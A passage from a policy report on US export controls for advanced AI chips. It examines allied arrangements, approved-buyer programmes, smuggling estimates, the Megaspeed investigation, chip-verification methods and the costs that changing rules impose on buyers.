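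A British manufacturer that wants this status applies to the British government, which vets it and passes its name to the State Department for a final decision. An American supplier can then confirm that the manufacturer is on the list, check that the goods are not on a list of excluded technologies, and ship them. The goods must stay with eligible organisations in the three countries unless someone gets separate permission.

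The United States also required the two countries to have export controls comparable to its own, and in August 2024 the State Department found that both did. Australia had amended its law that year, adding offences for passing on controlled goods and technology without a permit and removing most permit requirements for trade with its two partners.

AUKUS therefore combines the vetting of individual buyers with a test of their country's laws. This division of labour is sensible because British officials can visit a British factory without a diplomatic negotiation and prosecute its managers if they break the rules. The Commerce Department had no such help in China in 2008, when it could not arrange any visits to validated end users.

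The exemption applies to military goods under the State Department's rules, not to AI chips, which BIS controls under the EAR. Britain and Australia hardly need it for chips. The procedure would be more useful in Singapore or Saudi Arabia, but the United States would have to trust those governments to vet their own companies, as it came to trust Australia and Britain after decades of sharing intelligence with them.

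### What Pax Silica's members have promised

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Qatar and the UAE followed in January. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that India signed at the end of its own AI summit, after some observers thought it had missed its chance. The European Commission signed for the EU in June. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, and a separate statement on expanding access to AI had 35 signatories.

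The signatories accepted no binding duties. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the text as a declaration of intent with no new semiconductor policies. The declaration's most relevant promise covers the full range of AI technology, and says members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". It does not specify a number of chips, a deadline or an exemption from licensing.

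The wording has also become milder. In the December text, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories wanted to build only networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern", and to coordinate the enforcement of their policies. The version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website no longer mentions countries of concern and replaces coordination with cooperation. A government that trades heavily with China would find this version easier to sign, but it also commits that government to less.

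On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The declaration defines sensitive technologies broadly enough to include AI chips, and the signatories resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, security hubs for supply chains, and the security and resilience of AI. None is specifically about export licences, although the group on supply-chain cooperation could address them.

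Singapore was among the ten. The next day, BIS released the rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore. Qatar signed too, and its buyers still need licences. Approved buyers in the UAE are exempt under BIS's July rule, which the UAE negotiated separately.

Membership may bring other advantages. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) reported that when the UAE joined, its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, expected faster American approval of Emirati investments. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* mentions "concierge" services to help members buy American AI products. But soon after the launch, the initiative's founder, Jacob Helberg of the State Department, confirmed that his department still helped review every licence for advanced chips, according to the Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip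 Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

CEPA's *Pax Silica*, from another Washington think tank, finds the membership criteria unclear and the commitments vague. By contrast, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. Neither declaration changes any country's export law, so the signatories can hardly have blockaded the supply chain yet.

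| Arrangement | What members do | Effect on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar | Agree on control lists by consensus | No equivalent of 3A090; an older entry may catch some large systems |
| Equivalent-controls exception | Adopt the same controls as the United States | Not covered |
| AUKUS exemption | Vet their own companies and enforce comparable laws | Not covered |
| Pax Silica | Declare shared aims and form working groups | Within its subject, but no change to licensing |

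### EuroHPC, a jointly owned computing programme

Governments can also pool money to buy chips. The EU and more than 30 countries buy and run supercomputers through an EU body, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Its largest supercomputer, JUPITER, is at Jülich in western Germany and has about 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. Each contains an H100-class processor, so the machine has a TPP of roughly 380 million, more than 30 times the November rule's limit for Chinese customers.

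JUPITER will cost about €500 million to buy and run for six years. The EU pays half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. LUMI, in Kajaani, Finland, has more owners. The EU paid about half of its cost, and a group of countries led by Finland shared the rest.

Funders broadly share computing time according to how much they contributed. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share through open calls for proposals, which experts assess. The German partners allocate their half of JUPITER, and each country in the LUMI group gets time in proportion to its contribution. A small country can therefore get time on a very large machine without building one.

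Universities, public bodies and companies in the participating countries can apply for time on EuroHPC's supercomputers, mainly for research and innovation. Start-ups can get free time to train AI models. EuroHPC's founding rules capped paid commercial use at a fifth of the EU's share of computing time.

These rules depend mainly on where a user is established, while BIS considers where the user's ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese company's German subsidiary could qualify under the European rules unless EuroHPC excluded it on security grounds, but BIS would treat it as Chinese. A consortium that wanted to pool computing power and use American chips would have to agree on one definition of a user's nationality.

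When EuroHPC buys a new machine, the Commission holds half the votes and the participating states share the other half according to what they contribute, so neither side can approve a purchase without votes from the other.

None of these votes affects the supply of chips. JUPITER, Leonardo in Bologna and MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona rely on Nvidia processors, and LUMI relies on AMD's. A French company, SiPearl, has designed a European processor for a smaller part of JUPITER, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Although the United States could not remove the 24,000 chips from Jülich, it could block replacements and the next generation of chips, and a supercomputer usually falls behind within five or six years.

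Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the location of a shared machine would have mattered. Finland was among the 18 close allies, but Poland, Czechia and Estonia, which also helped pay for LUMI, were not. Their researchers could have kept using LUMI in Finland. If the same countries had put its successor in Poland, the chips would probably have needed an American licence and counted towards Poland's national limit, even though Finland and the EU were paying for most of them.

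### A treaty for advanced chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has proposed two more ambitious arrangements. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models his Secure Chips Agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards. An International AI Agency, which does not yet exist, would set the safeguards for AI and help check compliance. The agreement would develop in four stages:

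1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers and owners in a registry. They could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each company that handles a chip becomes responsible for it until the next one takes over. Inspectors audit companies at random, and if a chip has gone missing, the last recorded holder answers for it.
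3. Members require chip makers to build in security features, which could include proof of location, limits on connecting chips into large clusters, or a processor that disables the chip unless it receives regular approval.
4. Members stop selling large quantities of advanced chips to any state that does not take part in the agency's safeguards.

Members would regulate the most advanced AI systems at home, share information about their chips, and restrain their own exports. In return, they could keep importing advanced chips in large numbers, which outsiders could not do unless they later qualified by accepting the safeguards. Belfield's proposal would not cover small-scale computing or ordinary chips. He estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips.

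The registry would help in cases like that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company accused of diversion. If Megaspeed were the last recorded holder of the chips, inspectors could ask it to produce a random sample of them or show who had taken them. Singapore, as a member, would have a clear legal basis for helping the inspectors. Its current investigation concerns suspected false declarations, which are a different offence from breaking American export rules.

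Belfield thinks the agreement could work because the supply chain is concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so an outsider cannot stockpile enough to last. He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival supply chains, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE might resent it, much as some states resent the nuclear treaty for allowing only certain countries to have nuclear weapons.

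His reply to the charge of hostility towards China is less convincing now than in 2024, when he could argue that China had no access to advanced chips and that the agreement would at least offer it a way to get them. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell China chips as powerful as the H200. A government asked to accept inspections in exchange for chips could reasonably ask why China can buy some without joining. To make the exchange attractive, all the suppliers would have to keep their best chips for members, and the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to make separate deals.

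### A shared project led by the United States

Belfield also proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading technology companies build the largest AI computers together. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and EU countries such as the Netherlands and France. Belfield suggests that they might have to join the Secure Chips Agreement first.

The governments would first agree on a pilot project, commit money and order the next generation of chips in advance, since companies would already have bought the current one. They would then build a cluster and train an advanced model, with strict testing and enough security to withstand state spies. If this went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster.

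In the fourth stage, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it, but Belfield would not ban companies from training advanced models independently. Once the partnership had newer chips, it would pass the older ones on to licensed companies and public bodies in member countries.

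Adversaries could not join, because the risk of espionage would be too high. In the fifth stage, however, the partnership could share some information with them and perhaps allow inspections, to reassure them that it was not hiding a dangerous project. (Scher and Thiergart have set out *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that could support such checks.)

Each ally would bring money and whatever else it had to offer:

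| Contributor | Main contribution besides money |
|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Chips and the machines and materials to make them |
| United Kingdom, Canada | Researchers and close intelligence ties |
| Canada, France, Scandinavia | Cheap and plentiful electricity |
| American companies | Chip design, cloud computing and AI models |
| United States government | Land, permits, energy and security |

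In return, users in the member countries could access the finished models over a network, or licensed bodies there could hold copies of the weights. The computers would be in the United States under American guard, so cheap electricity in France or Scandinavia would be of little use to the main cluster unless the members accepted the extra cost and security risks of spreading it over several countries.

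Belfield compares this plan with a purely private project and a purely national one. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but behind a national project for security and last for feasibility. The case for sharing costs is now less clear. He expected that by 2030 a leading training run might need a 5-gigawatt data centre, an investment so large that a company might have to risk its future on it. American companies and Emirati investors are already planning a campus of that size in Abu Dhabi without such a partnership. Companies that can raise the money themselves have less reason to let governments control their chips.

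### American control or an allied vote

Belfield considers running the partnership by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted by contribution, as at the World Bank. He expects the United States to reject all of these, because each could lead to deadlock or leave it outvoted. More probably, the United States would make the decisions and consult its allies, who would have the right to leave if they disagreed.

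The case for the United States keeping control is strongest when something has gone wrong. If intelligence agencies learn that a data centre is serving the Chinese military, BIS can act within days. A committee of ten governments would first have to see the evidence, which might expose its source, and one of them might have a commercial reason to delay. Wassenaar shows that a member that becomes an opponent can use its veto to obstruct the others. Each additional government with access to the project's secrets also gives spies another target, although Belfield notes that several of the people who gave American nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union were American.

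The allies can reply that American control already depends on them. Nvidia cannot supply anyone without factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands and Japan. The allies have also seen the terms change quickly, most recently for the Korean factories in China and for buyers in Singapore. A government that helped write a rule is more likely to spend money enforcing it.

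Once a country has paid into a consortium, the right to leave is a weak substitute for a vote. Belfield's preferred model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States leads. Turkey invested in the programme and made parts for the aircraft, but the United States removed it in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. The security concern was serious, because the Russian system might have gathered information about the F-35. Even so, Turkey's investment gave it little protection against expulsion.

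The allies also can't easily threaten to build a project without the United States. Belfield thinks such a project could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian researchers, but he doubts Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk American military protection for it. The allies therefore have enough leverage to ask for a say, but probably not an equal say.

A workable agreement would separate emergencies from policy changes. The United States could keep the power to halt a suspicious shipment immediately, for perhaps 60 days, while members examined the evidence. Permanently removing a member's access, or tightening the terms for everyone, could require a vote, with the United States holding half the votes, as the European Commission does in EuroHPC. The United States could still block any loosening of the controls, but it would need some allied support to cut off a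 partner permanently. It would also have to promise to supply spare parts for installed chips during the dispute.

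## What approved buyers add to enforcement

Whoever holds the votes in a chip-sharing arrangement, an enforcer needs to know where the chips are after delivery, who owns them, who uses them and for what. A licence application can include all of this, but only as the buyer expected it to be before shipment. The seven arrangements differ in what information they collect after delivery and who checks it.

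| Arrangement | Where | Who owns | Who uses | For what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory VEU, from 2007 | Approved addresses | Owners named in the application | The factory itself | Use stated in the application | Four departments at entry, then BIS |
| Data Center VEU, October 2024 | Stock at approved sites, twice a year | Owners named in the application | Customer list, twice a year | Each customer's use, twice a year | Four departments at entry, then BIS |
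| AI Diffusion Rule approvals, January 2025 | Stock at each site, twice a year | Owners, foreign stakes and loans | Customer list, for National VEUs only | Limits on training advanced models | BIS, with a yearly outside assessment of security |
| UAE approved-entity list, July 2026 | No published reports | Name on the list | No published reports | No published reports | Secretary of Commerce at entry |
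| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Monthly supplier reports, for US-owned buyers in five countries | Ultimate parent, in the same reports | The data centre's checks on its customers | Online report for recommender systems | Supplier, then BIS |
| Company consortia | Nothing at designation | Nothing about the buyer | Nothing about the buyer | Target markets and sectors | Commerce for the sellers, BIS for any licence |
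| Government consortia | No reports on AI chips in force | None in force | None in force | None in force | Home governments, for military goods under AUKUS |

Only the October 2024 programme and the national version of its successor would have kept collecting answers to all four questions, and no company is known to have entered either. The UAE list covers far more chips in practice, but its publicly known requirements are the least demanding.

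Even in the stricter programmes, the operator would have supplied most of the information about itself. Ansari (2026) similarly argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that American chip controls in general rely on somebody being able to verify the user after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted firms from renting the chips, but do not provide the means to do so.

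### How many chips go astray

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. The median is nearly three times the 50,000 H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country over three years.

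Another method starts with the chips produced and looks for their owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million or so belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. This remainder shows how much room there is for chips to disappear, but it is not an estimate of smuggling, since many of those owners are probably lawful buyers that do not publish their purchases. Locating the chips is harder still. Epoch identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of them, although it looked only for large facilities.

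Chinese developers sometimes disclose which chips they use. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) found in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent had reported running experiments for one model on Nvidia's A100, and that a team behind another Tencent model had used eight H100s. Such disclosures are good evidence that the chips were used but poor evidence of smuggling, because Chinese companies could buy A100s freely before the controls and could often rent H100s abroad legally.

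Prosecutions provide firmer evidence, but they cover fewer chips. The Trump administration has charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Each billion dollars would buy 25,000 H100-class processors at about $40,000 each, including a share of the server. The government also claims an 18-fold increase in export-control penalties over the Biden administration, but one large settlement can change that figure substantially. An increase in cases may reflect more smuggling, better policing or both.

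### What investigators have established about Megaspeed

The most prominent suspected case is Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose purchases helped prompt the November rule. The US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean law enforcement officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

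Seventeen months after the visit, the two departments had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* notes that investigators have not established wrongdoing and that Huang's reported links to Chinese espionage are also only suspected.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The chronology gives her some support, since at least five months passed between the start of the investigation and the visit, and the only halt in sales that the departments describe was one Nvidia imposed itself.

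Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H100, in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Alice Huang. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that they first went to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Even if a manufacturer's record of its first customer is accurate, it may contain nothing about how the servers later reached Shanghai.

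Neither case shows whether advance approval works. Before November 2026, a company based in Singapore or Malaysia with no parent in China or another D:5 country could buy advanced chips without a licence, so it had no reason to submit to vetting. Megaspeed was a large buyer, so its case does cast doubt on one assumption behind approval, that large buyers are safer.

### BIS's few inspectors

BIS uses *end-use checks*, in which an official visits the site, to confirm that goods have stayed with their buyer. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered both South-East Asia and Australia. Embassy staff and agents sent from the United States also make visits. Together they carried out about 1,500 checks in the 2023 financial year, for every kind of controlled goods from machine tools to aircraft parts.

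The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, doubt that even this would close the gap, which they blame partly on the agency's outdated technology. They favour checks that exporters or independent auditors can carry out, with BIS deciding which results to follow up. BIS has no system yet for accrediting such auditors.

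### Why approval might help

With so few inspectors, BIS would benefit from having fewer buyers to watch. It expected ten applications for the Data Center VEU. If each company had one site, visiting every site twice a year would take 20 checks, just over 1 per cent of the 2023 total. Big sites are also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just over the November rule's limit for Chinese customers, about 760 H100s, could easily go undetected.

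BIS can also impose duties on a buyer as a condition of approval, when the buyer still has a reason to accept them. Avellar and Grunewald note that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require a buyer to keep an inventory of its chips. The Data Center VEU did require one. BIS's own licence and shipment records show what entered a country, but not what is still there. A duty to report also helps prosecutors, since a false report to BIS is itself an offence and may be easier to prove than the smuggling it conceals.

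The third advantage is the threat of cutting off future supply. This threat works best on operators that keep buying chips and does little to deter a trader who plans to make one large profit and close the business.

Reduced paperwork is the best supported of these advantages, since BIS expected 1,000 extra licence applications a year when it ended the approvals of three chip factories in China. The threat of withholding chips has probably changed behaviour too. G42 promised to give up Huawei equipment while it was seeking American chips, but it needed ordinary licences at the time, so approved status was not the cause. Nobody has yet shown that approval reduces diversion. There are almost no cases to study, because the Data Center VEU has no known members and the UAE list has operated for only five months.

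### Shell companies outside the system

A smuggler's shell company has little reason to apply for approval if it can buy elsewhere. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others reach users through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller's customer does later unless they knew of the plan or ignored warning signs, and a well-prepared shell company may show none.

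Approving the large buyers therefore reduces smuggling only if the remaining sales are properly checked. The AI Diffusion Rule would have left a gap by letting small buyers order up to 1,700 H100s a year on their own certificate. The November rule makes it harder to use a shell company in the five named countries, but a smuggler can set one up in a country where ordinary purchases need no licence.

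BIS could find every chip in place at ten approved sites while a reseller nearby was shipping servers to Shenzhen. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a similar problem when it concentrated on facilities that governments had declared and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country.

### Approved firms with the wrong customers

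An approved operator can keep every chip in its rack and still serve a customer that the controls aim to exclude. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* cites a New York Times description of A201, a planned data centre in Malaysia that would use hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to supply a large Chinese technology company. An inspector would have to look at the data centre's customer contracts to find the problem.

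The Times also reported that the operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led before he took office. This does not show favouritism, but it is a good reason to have several departments vote on approvals, as they did for validated end users, instead of leaving the decision to the Secretary alone, as with the UAE list.

Cloud companies already hold much of the evidence about their customers because they record chip-hours, processor types, power use and network traffic for billing. Ansari rates checks based on these records as deployable now. Their main weakness is that each company sees only the work it hosts, so a customer can avoid notice by dividing its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

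They also propose audits of the total computing work that each customer receives:

Total operations = peak operations per second × average utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

Running 1,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation yields about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (990 trillion per second × 0.4 × 7.776 million seconds × 1,000). This is about 3 per cent of the 10²⁶ operations that marked an advanced model under the AI Diffusion Rule.

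The November rule measures capacity instead, which is simpler to check but can give odd results. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the limit, while one that rents 1,000 for a week exceeds it, even though the first can do about 36 times as much work. An audit of total operations would catch the first company, as long as the provider had not falsified its logs.

### Inspections that fail or never happen

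Consent to inspection does little for enforcement unless inspectors actually visit, as Commerce's experience with the first approved factories in China showed. None of the published rules made approval depend on an inspection being completed by a set date, with shipments stopping otherwise. Such a condition would have made the company and its host government bear the consequences of delay.

An inspection can also give false assurance. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that, after the real servers had gone, the defendants allegedly prepared for an inspection by setting out non-working dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. An inspector who only counted machines and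 read the stickers could have been fooled.

### Checks that could make approval verifiable

Avellar and Grunewald examine ten methods that they think BIS, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year. Their ratings reflect their own judgement, not field tests. The most relevant ones for approved buyers are:

| Check | Question it helps to answer | Rated effectiveness | Main ways round it |
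|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Where | High | Dummy equipment, false identities |
| Remote video inspection | Where | Medium | Staged scenes, AI-generated video |
| Random return of chips | Where | High | Copied serial numbers, replica chips |
| Location check by signal delay | Where | High | Faster private lines, hacked reference servers |
| Enhanced customer screening | Who owns, who uses | Medium | Hidden owners, incomplete company data |
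| Audit of computing supplied | Who uses | Medium | Splitting work among providers |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | For what | Low | A front company in a plausible business |

The highest-rated methods all concern location. The lowest-rated method is comparing a customer's declared use with its business, which matters most if the worry is military work.

**Site inspections.** The Supermicro case suggests simple improvements to inspections. Inspectors can check the identity of the company's staff against names submitted beforehand, examine labels for tampering, and switch machines on. Once an Nvidia chip is running, they can verify its identity using a secret cryptographic key inside it, which is much harder to copy than a sticker. Because visits are expensive, Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for sites where another check has raised doubts.

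Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site. BIS could keep a register like the one in Belfield's treaty proposal, though it would struggle to cover resales abroad without help from other governments. BIS could then make *random return requests*, picking a few chips from the register and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Data centres already remove faulty processors, and operators in one study of 1,056 A100s and H100s replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, so a few extra removals should be manageable.

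A small random sample of chips can reveal a large diversion but will often miss a small one. Suppose an operator with 10,000 chips has secretly sold 1,000 of them. If BIS asks for 30 at random, the chance that all 30 are still there is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If the operator has sold only 100, that chance rises to 74 per cent, and BIS would have to ask for about 300 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

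In 2025, BIS suggested to National VEU applicants a method of verifying a chip's location by signal delay. The chip uses its secret key to sign a reply to a trusted reference server, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Singapore is about 3,800 kilometres from Shanghai, so a signal through optical fibre needs at least 38 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that answers a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds cannot be in Shanghai.

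A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light in fibre. However, ordinary internet routes are slower than a direct line, so the system must allow extra time, and a smuggler with a fast private connection could use that allowance to make a chip seem closer than it is. Someone who took over a reference server could also falsify the measurements. A dense network of servers near risky destinations would reduce both problems. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for Nvidia.

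The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not Singapore from nearby Johor or Hong Kong from Shenzhen. The method cannot track a chip that is switched off in a crate. BIS would have to treat a prolonged loss of contact as a warning sign, and it would need a register to know which chips had lost contact.

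On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a similar requirement. *Neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to provide location data for American government audits through its Fleet Intelligence software. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors. That is about half a per cent of Epoch's worldwide total, which includes chips in the United States. Nvidia gave no starting date. It also plans to inspect equipment at customers' sites, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for customers who refuse.

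Exporters and cloud companies can screen customers by collecting their ownership structure, directors, addresses and intended use, then comparing the names with official blacklists. Commercial software can search company registers for hidden connections, but its results are only as accurate as the registers. Screening works best before a sale. A customer may change owners a month later, so an approved operator would have to repeat the screening, and an independent auditor would have to check that it had.

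Finding out what customers do with the chips is harder. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals, according to Ansari, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even a correct result would show only that someone was training a model, not whether the model was for commercial or military use. Meters inside the chip could count operations more reliably. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to put into enough data centres.

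### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these checks for all advanced chip exports, whether or not the buyer has special status. House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By November, it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

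Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final defence bill. He did so shortly before a hearing with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The act was not yet law in early December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

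The industry's main objection has been that tracking might not work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the company did not respond to requests to confirm this. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible for processors running in data centres, though it proves little about whether tracking would withstand a determined smuggler.

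The March text would give Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably reveal illegal diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could choose "periodic on-site audits or inventories" instead of location checks, and objects that an operator who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The text allows surprise visits but does not require them.

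Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the final negotiations, so Commerce will probably still be able to choose between location checks and audits. Location checks could give BIS regular information about chips held by companies that never applied for approval, which would help most with shell companies. Audits would require site visits, and BIS does not have the staff to do them alone.

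## What approval costs buyers, allies and the US government

A cloud company has to choose a site and reserve electricity long before its chips arrive, so a change in the export rules during that time can be expensive. Suppose that in late 2024 three companies, in Japan, Malaysia and the UAE, each planned to buy 20,000 H100s (316 million TPP). All three are locally owned, and none has Chinese owners or customers. American rules would have required the following of them:

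| Buyer | Late 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule as written | Early 2026, without enforcement | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No licence | No licence, but a certificate that the supplier sends to BIS | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysia | No licence | Licence within the national limit, or National VEU status | No licence | Licence, reviewed case by case |
| UAE | Licence, or Data Center VEU status | Licence within the national limit, or National VEU status | Licence | No licence if on the approved list; otherwise a licence, with a presumption of approval |

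The White House said in January 2025 that the Diffusion Rule streamlined licensing for large and small orders. The Emirati company might have agreed, because the rule offered it a published route to more chips. The Malaysian company had needed no licence before, but under the rule its order would have used 40 per cent of Malaysia's national limit unless the company qualified as a National VEU.

BIS never enforced that requirement, so the Malaysian company could buy freely until 19 November 2026. But The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* relays a Bloomberg report on a July 2025 draft rule that would have restricted sales to both countries while giving American companies several months' relief. The company therefore had to plan around both the unenforced requirement and the draft, which BIS had not issued.

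The Emirati company's terms changed five times in just over two years: in October 2024, January and May 2025, and July and November 2026. The last change helped buyers who are not on the approved list. A&O Shearman reports that BIS now presumes approval for the UAE and for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, so the favourable review that BIS promised the investment firm MGX in July now gives it little advantage.

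Malaysia gets no such presumption, so a Malaysian company without Chinese customers now faces a less favourable standard than a Saudi one. Formally, the Malaysian application gets the same case-by-case review as a sale of H200s to China, although the conditions for the China sale are much stricter.

### The cost of waiting

BIS's estimate for the UAE rule in the Federal Register works out at $19 per application, which covers only the time needed to fill in the form. A month's delay, by contrast, would cost the Malaysian company about $20 million in revenue if it could rent out its chips for $2 an hour each and keep them busy 70 per cent of the time.

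Good figures on the delays are scarce. The EAR require BIS to resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but that limit excludes time officials spend waiting for certain things, including assurances from a foreign government. In the 2023 financial year, applications for all kinds of goods took a little over a month on average. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck, and an American official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years.

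Neither figure covers AI chips separately. G42 received its approval six months after President Trump announced the partnership with the UAE, but diplomacy probably took up much of that time.

The November 2026 rule stopped shipments more abruptly. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* relays a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia had told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. One cloud executive described "sheer chaos" because nobody knew how to apply for a licence. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

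Some of the confusion concerns the 90-day deadline. BIS set it for data centres already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) applies it to data centres in Malaysia generally. A new buyer has no deadline but cannot receive chips until it has a licence. Operators who know the deadline applies to them may still struggle because, as WilmerHale point out, the rule does not identify the prohibition their licences would lift.

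For orders in progress, BIS kept the old terms only for servers already in transit on 19 November, and only if they arrived within 30 days. A company whose 20,000 chips were due in several deliveries might therefore have received the first and had to wait for the rest.

### The price of qualifying

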